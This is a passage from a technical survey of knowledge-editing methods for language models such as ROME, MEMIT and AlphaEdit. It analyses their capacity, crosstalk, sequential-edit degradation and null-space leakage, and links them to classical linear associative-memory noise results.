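If n grows in proportion to d², ranking every right answer first is impossible, but the right answers can stay near the top. Barnfield and colleagues analyze the condition that the right answer outscores the average of its k strongest competitors, so at most k − 1 of them can rank above it. When k is 1% of the competitors, their formula gives a limit of about 0.123d² pairs, with recall for all but a vanishing fraction of keys.

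| Criterion | Condition for large d | Pairs at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | linearly independent keys | 4,096 |
| Ranked first, sum of products | d² > 8n log n | about 174,000 |
| Ranked first, best matrix | d² > 2n log n | about 630,000 |
| Top 1% by the averaging condition | n < 0.123d² | about 2.1 million |

With 2.1 million pairs, the top 1% contains about 21,000 answers, which is useful only if later layers can narrow them down.

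The figures for ranking and shortlists are asymptotic, and the real limits approach them slowly. Both groups simulated the ranking problem and found that matrices of moderate size hold more pairs than the threshold predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that replaces 2 log n with 2 log n − 3 log log n, which would raise the estimate from 630,000 pairs to about 860,000. The theorem also concerns square matrices, whereas the matrices that editors change typically take keys four times as long as the values they return.

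### Real keys

This threshold does not imply that an editor could write 630,000 facts into one layer, because it includes every pair in the matrix, even those the model learned in training. It also assumes that the keys are random and that the matrix is chosen using all the pairs at once.

Correlation between the entries of a key is not a problem in itself. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that capacity stays the same if keys follow a normal distribution with any full-rank second-moment matrix, because W can absorb the whitening. ROME does something similar when it multiplies by the inverse of C. Crosstalk becomes a problem when two keys remain nearly identical after whitening. Independent random keys with 6,400 entries typically have an overlap of about 1/80, and an overlap of 0.9 would practically never occur.

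Crosstalk does occur in real models. Hu and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and GPT-J families on 128 CounterFact facts that all the models complete correctly. For every layer, they recorded the key at the last token of each subject and calculated how much of an edit at each key would reach each of the others, which gives a 128-by-128 table of overlaps. The overlaps averaged about zero and most were very small, but the distribution had a heavy tail. Larger models had a sharper peak at zero.

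The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky are one of the pairs with the highest overlap in the first layer. In GPT-2 Small, an edit to Mayakovsky would apply 98% of its correction to Bukovsky, while an edit to Bukovsky would apply 87% to Mayakovsky. The two numbers differ because each overlap is normalized by the squared whitened length of its edit key. In all four models for which Hu and colleagues list pairs, the overlap between the two men is at least 0.95 in at least one direction, and in GPT-J it is 1.00. They conclude that if an edit in this layer changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model would give French for Bukovsky too.

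Shared spelling seems to explain such pairs better than closely related knowledge, the explanation Hu and colleagues give. Their lists also pair Mac OS X 10.1 with Windows 8.1, the Honda S2000 with Windows 2000, and the Honda CBX motorcycle with the video game Final Fantasy X. In the first layer, the key at the last token of a name depends mostly on that token. In GPT-J's first layer it depends only on that token, because the feed-forward part runs alongside attention instead of after it, so two names that end in the same token have exactly the same key. This would explain why seven pairs in the GPT-J list have an overlap of 1.00 while the next highest value is 0.13.

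Editors usually work in later layers, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name, so the first-layer figures probably overstate the risk of mixing up two people. But they don't show that later layers are safe. Hu and colleagues found lower kurtosis there and interpreted it as more overlap between facts. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has a few extreme values and many tiny ones, so it also falls when the extreme values disappear. Lower kurtosis therefore doesn't establish which layers are safer to edit.

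### Edits made one after another

When an editor makes a series of ROME edits, each one starts from the matrix that the previous edit left behind. Edit i has edit key kᵢ, match vector uᵢ and correction rᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ, and it adds rᵢuᵢᵀ. After n edits the matrix is

Wₙ = W₀ + r₁u₁ᵀ + r₂u₂ᵀ + … + rₙuₙᵀ

Multiplying by a key k that nobody edited gives

Wₙk = W₀k + p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

where pᵢ = uᵢ·k is the overlap of k with edit i. The interference at k is the sum of all the corrections, each weighted by its overlap. For the key of an earlier edit j, the sum starts later. The matrix returned exactly vⱼ just after edit j, so only edits j + 1 to n disturb it. The newest edit is therefore intact, while the oldest has been exposed to all the others.

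Hu and colleagues state that this interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity unless the overlaps are zero. They support this with an experiment in which they kept editing GPT-J with ROME, and its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them. The experiment shows that damage builds up, but it doesn't measure how fast the interference grows.

Their own measurements suggest slower growth. Suppose that the overlaps are independent with mean zero and typical size ω, and that every correction has length R. The squared length of the sum consists of n terms of the form pᵢ²R², which average ω²R², and cross terms such as 2p₁p₂(r₁·r₂), which average zero. The typical length is then

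ωR√n

which grows with the square root of the number of edits. With ω = 1/80, the interference after 100 edits is one-eighth of a correction, and it matches a whole correction only after 6,400 edits. Linear growth would get there after 80.

Crosstalk grows linearly only if the overlaps with a given key tend to have the same sign and the corrections share a direction. Even a small bias is eventually enough. If the overlaps with one key average 0.001 and the corrections all point the same way, the systematic part of the crosstalk exceeds the random part after about 160 edits. A plot of the overall distribution would not reveal a mean that small, so Hu and colleagues' finding of zero mean does not rule this out. Edits often share features, such as a relation or a kind of answer, that could produce such a bias.

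*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also derives a linear law, but only for the worst case, in which the perturbations from successive edits are coherent. Its measurements show that even this law stops holding as edits accumulate, because repeated editing shifts the directions in which the model's internal states vary most and least. The damage is then more than a growing error in one fixed direction.

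Independent crosstalk alone seems too weak to explain how soon models fail. According to Hu and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT cause severe degradation after dozens or hundreds of successive edits, when the square-root estimate of crosstalk is still well below the size of one correction. The heavy tail of overlaps, a direction shared among corrections, or corrections that grow as the model deteriorates could each explain the earlier failure. So could a single badly scaled edit, like those ROME's released code produced.

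### Capacity or procedure?

Sequential edits can fail because of how the editor adds the facts, even when the matrices have room for them. Liu and colleagues compared sequential and batch editing on Llama 3 8B with up to 10,000 CounterFact edits. Sequential editing failed after 2,000 edits, both with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, which tries to leave a sample of preserved keys unaffected. The success of the edits and the model's general language ability both dropped sharply. When MEMIT wrote the facts in one batch, the model still worked at 10,000.

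MEMIT's sequential formula protects the keys from the original text sample but takes no account of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues give an update that does, and that produces exactly the batch solution after every step. With equal weights on old and new pairs, it simplifies to

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + (vⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼkⱼ₊₁)kⱼ₊₁ᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

where A is K₀K₀ᵀ plus the product kkᵀ for every edit key so far, including the new one. This is the standard way to update a least-squares fit as data arrive. The editor needs to keep only A and the current weights, and does not have to store the earlier pairs. The equivalence holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can build up over many steps.

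Liu and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the size of the edited weights, assuming that keys and corrections stay below a fixed length. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the bound grows linearly with the number of edits, because each update can add up to a fixed amount. For methods that add earlier edit keys to the protected ones, the matrix A grows with each edit, so the t-th update adds at most an amount proportional to 1/t, and the bound grows logarithmically. In the batch solution, the sum of corrections and A grow together, so the bound stays constant.

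Like the linear law above, these bounds describe the worst case, and they do not predict when a model will fail. AlphaEdit belongs to the group with the logarithmic bound and did considerably better than MEMIT, but it had also failed by 2,000 edits. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) comes closer to measuring the interference. It defines the noise each edit receives from all the others, and reports that the performance of MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B falls as the average noise rises. Both quantities change as edits accumulate, so the correlation alone does not prove the noise is the cause.

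### Two facts about one subject

Batch editing doesn't help when two edits require different values for the same key, because a matrix can return only one value per key. For example, an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location and an edit to its architect have the same key at "Tower" (an overlap of exactly 1), since the words after a subject's name cannot affect its key.

With ROME, the second edit replaces the first. The matrix returns the second value at the shared key, and the first fact survives only if the search for that value happened to preserve it. EMMET has no solution at all, since the matrix D that it must invert has two identical columns. MEMIT compromises. For m facts with one shared key, its formula adds

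(s/(1 + ms)) (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

to the output at that key, where s is the same quantity as for a single edit. Each fact receives less than 1/m of its own correction, plus equal shares of the corrections for all the others. With ten facts about one person, each gets less than a tenth, which may be far below its required overlap.

CounterFact rarely tests multiple edits to the same subject, because its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a test set that does, called S2RKE. Its 22,064 records cover only 4,503 subjects, with at least three facts for each and 4.9 on average. They tried six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and a MEMIT variant called PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. The other three methods showed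 little difference, but they were less effective to begin with.

Duan and colleagues tested which edits suffer by comparing sequences of edits in which the first and last edits shared a subject with sequences in which they did not. The first edit scored much lower when the subject was shared, so the later edit had damaged the earlier one. When they used MEMIT to edit two facts about one subject, the cosine similarity of the two keys was close to 1.

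Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) isolated the effect more cleanly in *MEMIT-Merge*. They wrote 100 facts about a single "John Smith", then 100 facts with the same relations and answers about 100 different people. Batch size made almost no difference to MEMIT's success rate when the people were different, but for John Smith the rate dropped sharply with only two facts in the batch and fell below 50% with ten.

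They also varied the wording. In "John Smith's father is", the relation comes after the name, so every fact about him has the same key. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes first, and attention can carry it into the key. With this wording, keys for different facts about the same person were 10.5 apart on average in Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with about 26 for different people. In separate tests on batches with average distances of 0, 10 and 25, success fell as the keys got closer together.

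Their repair, MEMIT-Merge, gives each subject one value. It searches for a single vector that makes the model give the right answer to all the edited questions about that subject, then writes the vector once. For batches in which MEMIT succeeds about half the time, MEMIT-Merge succeeds more than 90% of the time. With 100 facts, the repair is only partial:

| Efficacy with 100 facts | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
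|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Specificity scores were misleading in this test. MEMIT scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when all the facts were about John Smith, higher than when they were about different people. Dong and colleagues attribute this to most of the edits failing to change anything.

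Merging removes the conflict in the matrix, but one value vector at one token now has to encode 100 answers, and later layers have to pick out the one that fits the question. An editor who receives the facts one at a time also has to keep a record of the earlier ones, because each new fact requires searching for a value that satisfies all of them.

The problem persists in large mixed batches. *EAMET* (2025) reports writing 10,000 zsRE facts at once into three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The efficacy of existing methods declined as the number of facts per subject increased, while that of the paper's own new editor stayed nearly stable. Generalization to paraphrases remains weak even after merging. MEMIT-Merge scored between 0.32 and 0.44 on generalization with 100 John Smith facts, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 for different people. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) attributes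 much of the poor generalization in same-subject editing to the second-moment matrix C, the part of the formula meant to protect unrelated facts.

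## Can an edit leave existing knowledge exactly unchanged?

ROME and MEMIT keep the disturbance to other keys small only on average. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make it exactly zero for a sample of preserved keys. Its algebra is correct but requires a condition that real keys do not meet.

### The argument for a null-space edit

As before, K₀ has the preserved keys as its columns, and Δ is the matrix that an edit adds to W. The argument has four steps:

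1. The edited matrix returns Wk + Δk for a key k, so the value of k stays the same exactly when Δk = 0.
2. Let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the directions perpendicular to every preserved key. Then Pk = 0 for each preserved key.
3. Whatever matrix M an editor would like to add, the product MP has no effect on preserved keys, because MPk = 0.
4. The editor can therefore choose M to fit the new facts and drop MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old ones.

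Fang and colleagues call the directions that P keeps the null space. Their K₀ has 100,000 columns, which come from randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, so they work with the smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ instead. It has the same null space, because if K₀K₀ᵀx = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx, the squared length of K₀ᵀx, is also zero, so x is perpendicular to every preserved key. Each eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along its eigenvector, so it is zero only when every preserved key is perpendicular to that eigenvector. P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.

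AlphaEdit then chooses M to minimize

‖(W + MP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖MPK_p‖² + β‖MP‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, and β sets a penalty on the size of the update. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + βI)⁻¹

with R = V₁ − WK₁ as before. For a single edit with no earlier ones, it reduces to

Δ = (q/(q + β)) ruᵀ, where q = k*ᵀPk* and u = Pk*/q

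This is again one correction scaled by the overlap, with P replacing C⁻¹. Preserved keys have exactly zero overlap. The edit key receives the fraction q/(q + β) of the correction, where q is the squared length of the part of k* orthogonal to every preserved key. The edit is weak when that part is short, and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) warns of this for edit keys that lie largely in the directions that existing keys use most.

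In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit key was (10, 1). If the editor preserves the key (10, 0), P removes the first coordinate and the match vector becomes (0, 1).

| Key | Overlap with ROME | Overlap when preserving (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the edit key | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (10, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The edit does not affect the preserved key, (10, 0), but it now has an overlap of −1 with (10, −1), which ROME's edit did not affect. Preserving (10, −1) as well would leave no direction for the edit, because the two keys together span the plane.

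### Why exact preservation leaves no room

If the preserved keys span the whole key space, whatever its dimension, only the zero update leaves all their values exactly unchanged. Every key is then a linear combination of preserved keys, so an update that gives zero for each preserved key gives zero for every key. The edit key therefore keeps its old value too.

Samples of ordinary text span the key space, as Gupta and colleagues note. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, while MEMIT computes its statistics from 44 million tokens, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025). The earlier methods need a sample that spans the space so that they can invert the second-moment matrix, but this is a problem for AlphaEdit because an invertible matrix has no nonzero vectors in its null space. Liu, Liu and Li conclude in *BetaEdit* (2026) that K₀K₀ᵀ is typically full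 rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector.

An editor could restore a null space by preserving fewer keys. With 5,000 preserved keys in GPT-2 XL, the null space would have at least 1,400 dimensions, but the guarantee would cover only those keys and their linear combinations.

*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) finds the same limit in a different kind of model, which scores the facts in a knowledge graph. An edit to this model can adjust 256 numbers, and each score that must stay fixed can remove one degree of freedom. For 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, no degrees of freedom remained, so any change to those numbers would alter at least one protected score.

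Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. Their released code uses a threshold of 0.02, according to *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026). With either threshold, PK₀ is no longer exactly zero, so the guarantee is only approximate.

### A bound on the leakage

How approximate it is follows from the eigenvalues. Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ and eᵢ the corresponding eigenvectors of length 1. The squared change in the values of all the preserved keys together is

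‖ΔK₀‖² = μ₁‖Δe₁‖² + μ₂‖Δe₂‖² + …

The projection sets Δeᵢ to zero wherever μᵢ exceeds the threshold τ. In every remaining term, μᵢ is at most τ, and the terms ‖Δeᵢ‖² add up to ‖Δ‖². Therefore

‖ΔK₀‖ ≤ √τ ‖Δ‖

Liu and colleagues call the left side knowledge leakage. With τ = 0.02, it can reach 14% of the size of the update. This limit is proportional to the square root of τ, so cutting it to a tenth requires a threshold a hundred times lower. The bound also holds for a series of edits made with the same P, if Δ is the sum of all the updates.

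The scale of K₀K₀ᵀ affects what the bound limits. If an editor applies the threshold after dividing the matrix by the number of keys, as ROME does to get C, the bound limits the root-mean-square change per key. With 100,000 keys, the total can then be about 316 times larger. In both cases the bound covers the sample as a whole, so most of the leakage can still fall on a few keys.

An update can satisfy AlphaEdit's constraint and still leak. Sugawara and Okada measured how much of an ordinary AlphaEdit update lay outside the permitted directions and found about 0.0003%, which is within rounding error. They point out that this confirms the update meets the constraint but doesn't show that the leakage is zero.

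The projection also places no limit on the other factor, ‖Δ‖. That is the job of the size penalty. In the single-edit formula, the size of the update is ‖r‖√q/(q + β), which is largest when q = β. It can therefore never exceed

‖r‖/(2√β)

The implementations that Liu and colleagues describe use β = 10, as do those that Sugawara and Okada describe. At that value, the update is at most 0.16 times the size of the correction. With β = 0.00001, it could be 158 times the size of the correction.

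### Good scores despite the leakage

AlphaEdit nevertheless performs well over a few thousand edits. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with these results:

| After 2,000 edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 89.5% |
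| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% | 78.5% |

Llama 3 8B kept its original scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. The scores of models edited with the older methods were approaching zero after 2,000 edits.

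Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the CounterFact experiments and got within about one point of every AlphaEdit figure in the table, but they could not reproduce the reported quality of the generated text. Part of the discrepancy came from a text-generation function in the released code that seemed to mishandle batches of prompts. After they replaced it, the unedited models scored closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the remaining fault lies in the code or in the editing. The scores in the table would not reveal incoherent text because they all compare probabilities.

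The table shows that AlphaEdit changes facts it was not meant to change. Specificity on Llama 3 8B fell by nearly 22 points. Even an exact guarantee would not have ruled this out, because it would cover only the sampled Wikipedia keys, not the neighboring subjects in CounterFact.

Liu and colleagues measured leakage on the sampled keys themselves over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero and kept growing, and it was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT is not claimed to preserve knowledge exactly. The difference between the two methods' objectives may explain this. MEMIT's penalty grows with the eigenvalue, so it penalizes changes along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.019 more than along one with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. AlphaEdit treats the two directions the same, so its updates can use the more heavily occupied one without extra penalty.

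### Projection or regularization?

If the projection leaks this much, something else may be protecting the model. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of AlphaEdit separately, mainly on Llama 3 8B with about 1,000 successive CounterFact edits.

Yang and colleagues found that the default projector is almost the identity matrix, which would change nothing. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries, but only a few dozen directions have eigenvalues above the threshold. When they switched the projector off and kept everything else the same, efficacy, generalization and specificity barely changed over most of the range of β.

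Changing β, which sets the strength of the size penalty, had a much larger effect. With β = 0.00001, all three scores collapsed and the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during editing. With β = 0.0001, the size of the updates had large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upward it stayed bounded. The exact value mattered little between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama 3 8B, 1.6 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.4 on Olmo 3 7B.

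The bound explains this pattern because the leakage limit is √τ times the size of the update, and the projector fixes only √τ. Lowering β from 10 to 0.00001 raises the upper limit on the size of a single update a thousandfold for the same correction. If a large update then damages the model, the next corrections may also be larger, and the projector does not limit this growth.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the threshold τ so that P removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply. A lower τ reduces the leakage limit, but the extra directions that P removes also contain parts of the edit key, so q shrinks and the edit key receives a smaller fraction of the correction. If τ fell below the smallest eigenvalue, P would remove every direction and the update would be zero, as in the full-rank argument.

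The bound does not explain why switching the projector off did so little harm. Without P, updates can use the few dozen directions with the largest eigenvalues, where each unit of change disturbs the sample most. The term K_pK_pᵀ, which penalizes disturbing earlier edits, may explain the result. If edit keys share these directions with ordinary keys, the penalty soon becomes large along them and partly substitutes for the projector.

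Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the projector does help. The paper's method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and penalizes changes to each weight according to its Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave every weight the same penalty, which turns the method into AlphaEdit without a projector. At β = 0.001, specificity was 72.2% for this control and 75.0% for AlphaEdit with its projector. Reshuffling the edits changed AlphaEdit's specificity by only about 0.3 points, so the difference is probably real.

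FisherEdit reached 75.7%. Its average score exceeded that of the best-tuned AlphaEdit by 0.3 points on Llama 3 8B, 1.9 on Qwen2.5 7B and 1.0 on Olmo 3 7B. Its penalty is approximate by design and does not guarantee exact preservation.

### Beyond a few thousand edits

Suresh and Hariharan continued editing up to 10,000 facts. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was above 97% on all four models they tested at this length. After 5,000, it was between 48% and 49% on all four, about what a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score, because CounterFact compares only two answers. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% and Llama 3 8B to 69.4%, but GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B had not recovered.

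They suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, and leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. A full null space seems an unlikely cause of the failures, because GPT-J's keys have more than twice as many entries as GPT-2 XL's. GPT-J should have had room for many more edits, yet both models had failed by the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 95.9% on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, although they wrote the facts one at a time and required the new answer to be the model's top choice. The damage to Llama 3 8B has more support. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

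Liu and colleagues attribute much of the damage in long editing runs to the total change in the weights. They studied history-aware editing, which adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected ones, as the K_p term in AlphaEdit does. This protects earlier edits, as expected, but it also preserves the model's general abilities, which is harder to explain. According to their theorem, history-aware updates add up to a smaller total change than updates that ignore earlier edits. A smaller total change also lowers the upper bound on leakage given above.

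The theorem assumes that no two updates work against each other, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries never add up to a negative number. For two single-fact updates, that sum is (rᵢ·rⱼ)(uᵢ·uⱼ). If the signs of these dot products were random, about half of all pairs would violate the assumption. The theorem therefore covers the more dangerous case, where edits push the matrix in similar directions, but not the case where they push in opposing directions.

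Experiments on Llama 3 8B support the conclusion more broadly. Over 2,000 edits, the history-aware version of the update changed the weights less in total. Two alternatives also reduced the total change: doubling MEMIT's weight on old knowledge, and protecting the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead of the real edit keys. However, both made the edits less successful.

BetaEdit, the repair that Liu and colleagues propose, brings back the penalty that AlphaEdit had dropped:

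Δ = RK₁ᵀP(βI + (K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ)P)⁻¹

BetaEdit also recomputes P every 1,000 edits, so that the projection covers earlier edit keys as well as the original sample. *EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the projector during editing. If P were the identity, BetaEdit's formula would be history-aware MEMIT with an added penalty on size. BetaEdit therefore does not preserve old facts exactly. Like MEMIT, it balances them against new ones.

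In the longest tests, Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts one at a time, using history-aware versions of all three methods below. They counted an answer only if it was the model's top choice. By this strict measure, the unedited Llama 3 8B had a specificity of about 22%.

| Llama 3 8B on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 5,000 edits | 87.1% | 65.4% | 14.4% |
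| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit, 5,000 edits | 89.0% | 62.4% | 15.1% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit, 10,000 edits | 73.2% | 57.4% | 10.2% |

BetaEdit was the only one of these methods that still worked after 10,000 edits, but its specificity had fallen by more than half. Its advantage also depends on the test set. On zsRE, history-aware MEMIT still had an efficacy of 93.2% after 10,000 edits to the same model, compared with 96.6% for BetaEdit, and MEMIT's specificity was slightly higher.

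On Llama 3 8B, removing either the restored penalty or the updated projector reduced efficacy to zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered efficacy by less than one point. The updated projector probably differs a great deal from AlphaEdit's original, which may explain why it mattered on Llama 3 8B even though Yang and colleagues found that the original hardly matters. Edit keys enter the updated projector at full weight, so 1,000 edits could push up to 1,000 additional directions over the threshold, while the original removes only a few dozen.

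Protecting earlier edits also works only if their keys differ from those of new edits. When Liu and colleagues used history-aware editing on Llama 3 8B, efficacy after 300 edits was 96.8% if they wrote the edits at the subject's name, but 54.7% if they wrote them at the last token of the prompt. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so protecting one edit there interferes with the next. The same happens when several edits concern one subject.

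### Keys outside the sample

All of these methods estimate existing knowledge from a finite sample of text. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes its projector once, from a fixed sample, so its guarantee applies only to that sample. Sugawara and Okada consider a setting where several hospitals might share a projector computed from Wikipedia, and nobody knows whether it would cover the knowledge that each hospital needs to preserve.

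Even a key in the sample may not be protected if it is unusual. Suppose one key in 100,000 has a component of 10 along a direction that no other key uses. In the averaged matrix, that direction has an eigenvalue of 100/100,000, or 0.001, which is far below the threshold, so AlphaEdit allows updates along it. An update entirely along this direction would change that key's value by 10 times the size of the update, but the root-mean-square change over the sample would be only about 0.03 times the size of the update. A rare subject may be recognizable mainly by features that few other keys share, and the threshold allows updates along those directions.

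The choice of sample may therefore matter as much as the strength of the projection. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, collected the keys of 10,000 named entities and found the directions that those keys use most. They removed these directions from the edit key, reasoning that they carry what entities have in common, such as being a proper noun. They report much higher specificity than AlphaEdit on Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, with no loss of editing success. Yang and colleagues found a worse trade-off when they strengthened a projection based on general text. But SUIT also restricts how the editor searches for the desired value, so the new edit key may account for only part of the improvement.

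## Retrieval when the key is noisy

Unlike a preserved key, the key of a reworded question should trigger the edit. But it usually differs from k* by some vector δ, because the words before the subject have changed. Engineers who built linear memories for images and sensor readings had the same problem and called the difference noise. They found that the calculation used to remove crosstalk can make a memory far more sensitive to noise.

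### How exact recall amplifies noise

The least-squares memory comes from *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* by Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973). Its matrix is VK⁺, where the columns of K are the stored keys, the columns of V are their values, and K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that don't have one. If the stored keys are linearly independent, the memory recalls their values exactly.

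Stiles and Denq (1985), in *On the Effect of Noise on the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse Associative Memory*, simulated lookups with noisy keys. When each value equaled its key, as in a memory that restores damaged pictures, recall improved the noise-to-signal ratio as long as there were fewer pairs than entries in a key. When values and keys differed, recall could make the ratio much worse, especially as the number of pairs approached the number of entries. This happened because the formula contains a matrix inverse, which can grow without limit even when the keys are linearly independent.

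When two keys point in nearly the same direction, a small error in the input key can cause a large error in the retrieved value. Let k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.995, 0.1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. To return v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂, the memory has to weight v₁ by the dot product of the input with (1, −9.95), and v₂ by its dot product with (0, 10). Suppose we look up k₁ with an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate. The weights for (1, 0.1) are 0.005 and 1, so the memory returns almost exactly v₂. If the two values are perpendicular and have length 1, the error of 0.1 in the key becomes an error of 1.41 in the value. If the values are the keys themselves, the memory returns (1, 0.1), and the error is still 0.1.

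Wechsler and Zimmerman, in *Invariant Object Recognition Using a Distributed Associative Memory*, give a general rule for noise that is independent and equally strong in every entry. For an m × m matrix M, the ratio of output noise variance to input noise variance is the sum of the squared entries of M, divided by m. When keys and values are the same and the n stored vectors are linearly independent, M is a projection and the ratio is n/m, which is at most 1. Otherwise the entries of M have no upper limit, so neither does the ratio. Edited layers fall in this second case because their keys and values have different numbers of entries.

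### Trading exactness for stability

Murakami and Aibara (1987), in *An Improvement on the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse Associative Memory*, split the recall error into dependency error, which comes from linear dependence among the keys, and noise error, which comes from noise in the input. One small eigenvalue of the key matrix's product with its transpose can make the noise error very large. Dropping that eigenvalue from the calculation removes the noise error it causes but adds dependency error.

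In the two-key example, the eigenvalues are 1.995 and 0.005. If we eliminate the smaller one, the memory no longer distinguishes the keys and returns the average of v₁ and v₂ for both, so a clean key now gives an error of 0.71. But the memory now multiplies noise by at most 0.71, whereas before it multiplied noise in the worst direction by 14. Elimination therefore reduces the error only if noise in that direction is typically larger than about 0.05.

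Kalaba, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1992), in *Linear and Nonlinear Associative Memories for Parameter Estimation*, used a memory to estimate how a point was rotating from its position at ten successive times. Each key listed the 20 coordinates, and each value held the angular velocity and the starting angle. With exact coordinates, a memory built from 231 pairs estimated an angular velocity of 0.35 as 0.36. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the coordinates, the estimate was −31.3. The estimate was so far off because the 20 weights for angular velocity form a vector of length about 336, so noise of 0.1 per coordinate typically causes an error of about 34.

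They then rebuilt the memory from keys that already contained noise of the same kind. The new estimate was 0.43, and the sum of the squared weights fell from about 132,000 to 1.65. Kalaba and colleagues showed that storing n noisy keys is equivalent, on average, to choosing W to minimize

‖WK − V‖² + nσ²‖W‖²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Statisticians call the second term a ridge penalty. It adds nσ² to every eigenvalue of KKᵀ before the inversion, which matters a great deal for the small eigenvalues and hardly at all for the large ones. The price is a loss of accuracy on clean keys. In a version of the memory that also used products of coordinates, the largest relative error in velocity for exact observations rose from 0.002 to 0.037.

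Olivier (1988) described another design, which returns the exact value for a clean key and, subject to that constraint, minimizes squared error for corrupted keys. *Linear Associative Memories with Optimal Rejection to Colored Input Noise* (Zou and Lu, 1997) extended the approach to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, both with and without requiring unbiased recall.

The stored keys may be noisy too. Raghunath and Cherkassky (1994), in *Noise performance of linear associative memories*, found that such noise significantly degrades the pseudoinverse memory and hardly affects Kohonen's sum of products. But in their conference paper, *Analysis of the Noise Performance of Associative Memories* (1992), they reported that the pseudoinverse performs better overall, except when the input is very noisy or the number of pairs is close to the number of entries in a key. Cherkassky,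 Fassett and Vassilas (1991), in *Linear algebra approach to neural associative memories and noise performance*, concluded that the sum of products handles noise better for classifiers, which only have to choose the right category.

Both the stored key and the lookup key in an edit are noisy, because k* is only an average and a user's question produces a different key. ROME also uses an inverse, C⁻¹, to separate the edit key from ordinary keys, and this kind of inverse amplified the noise in the classical memories.

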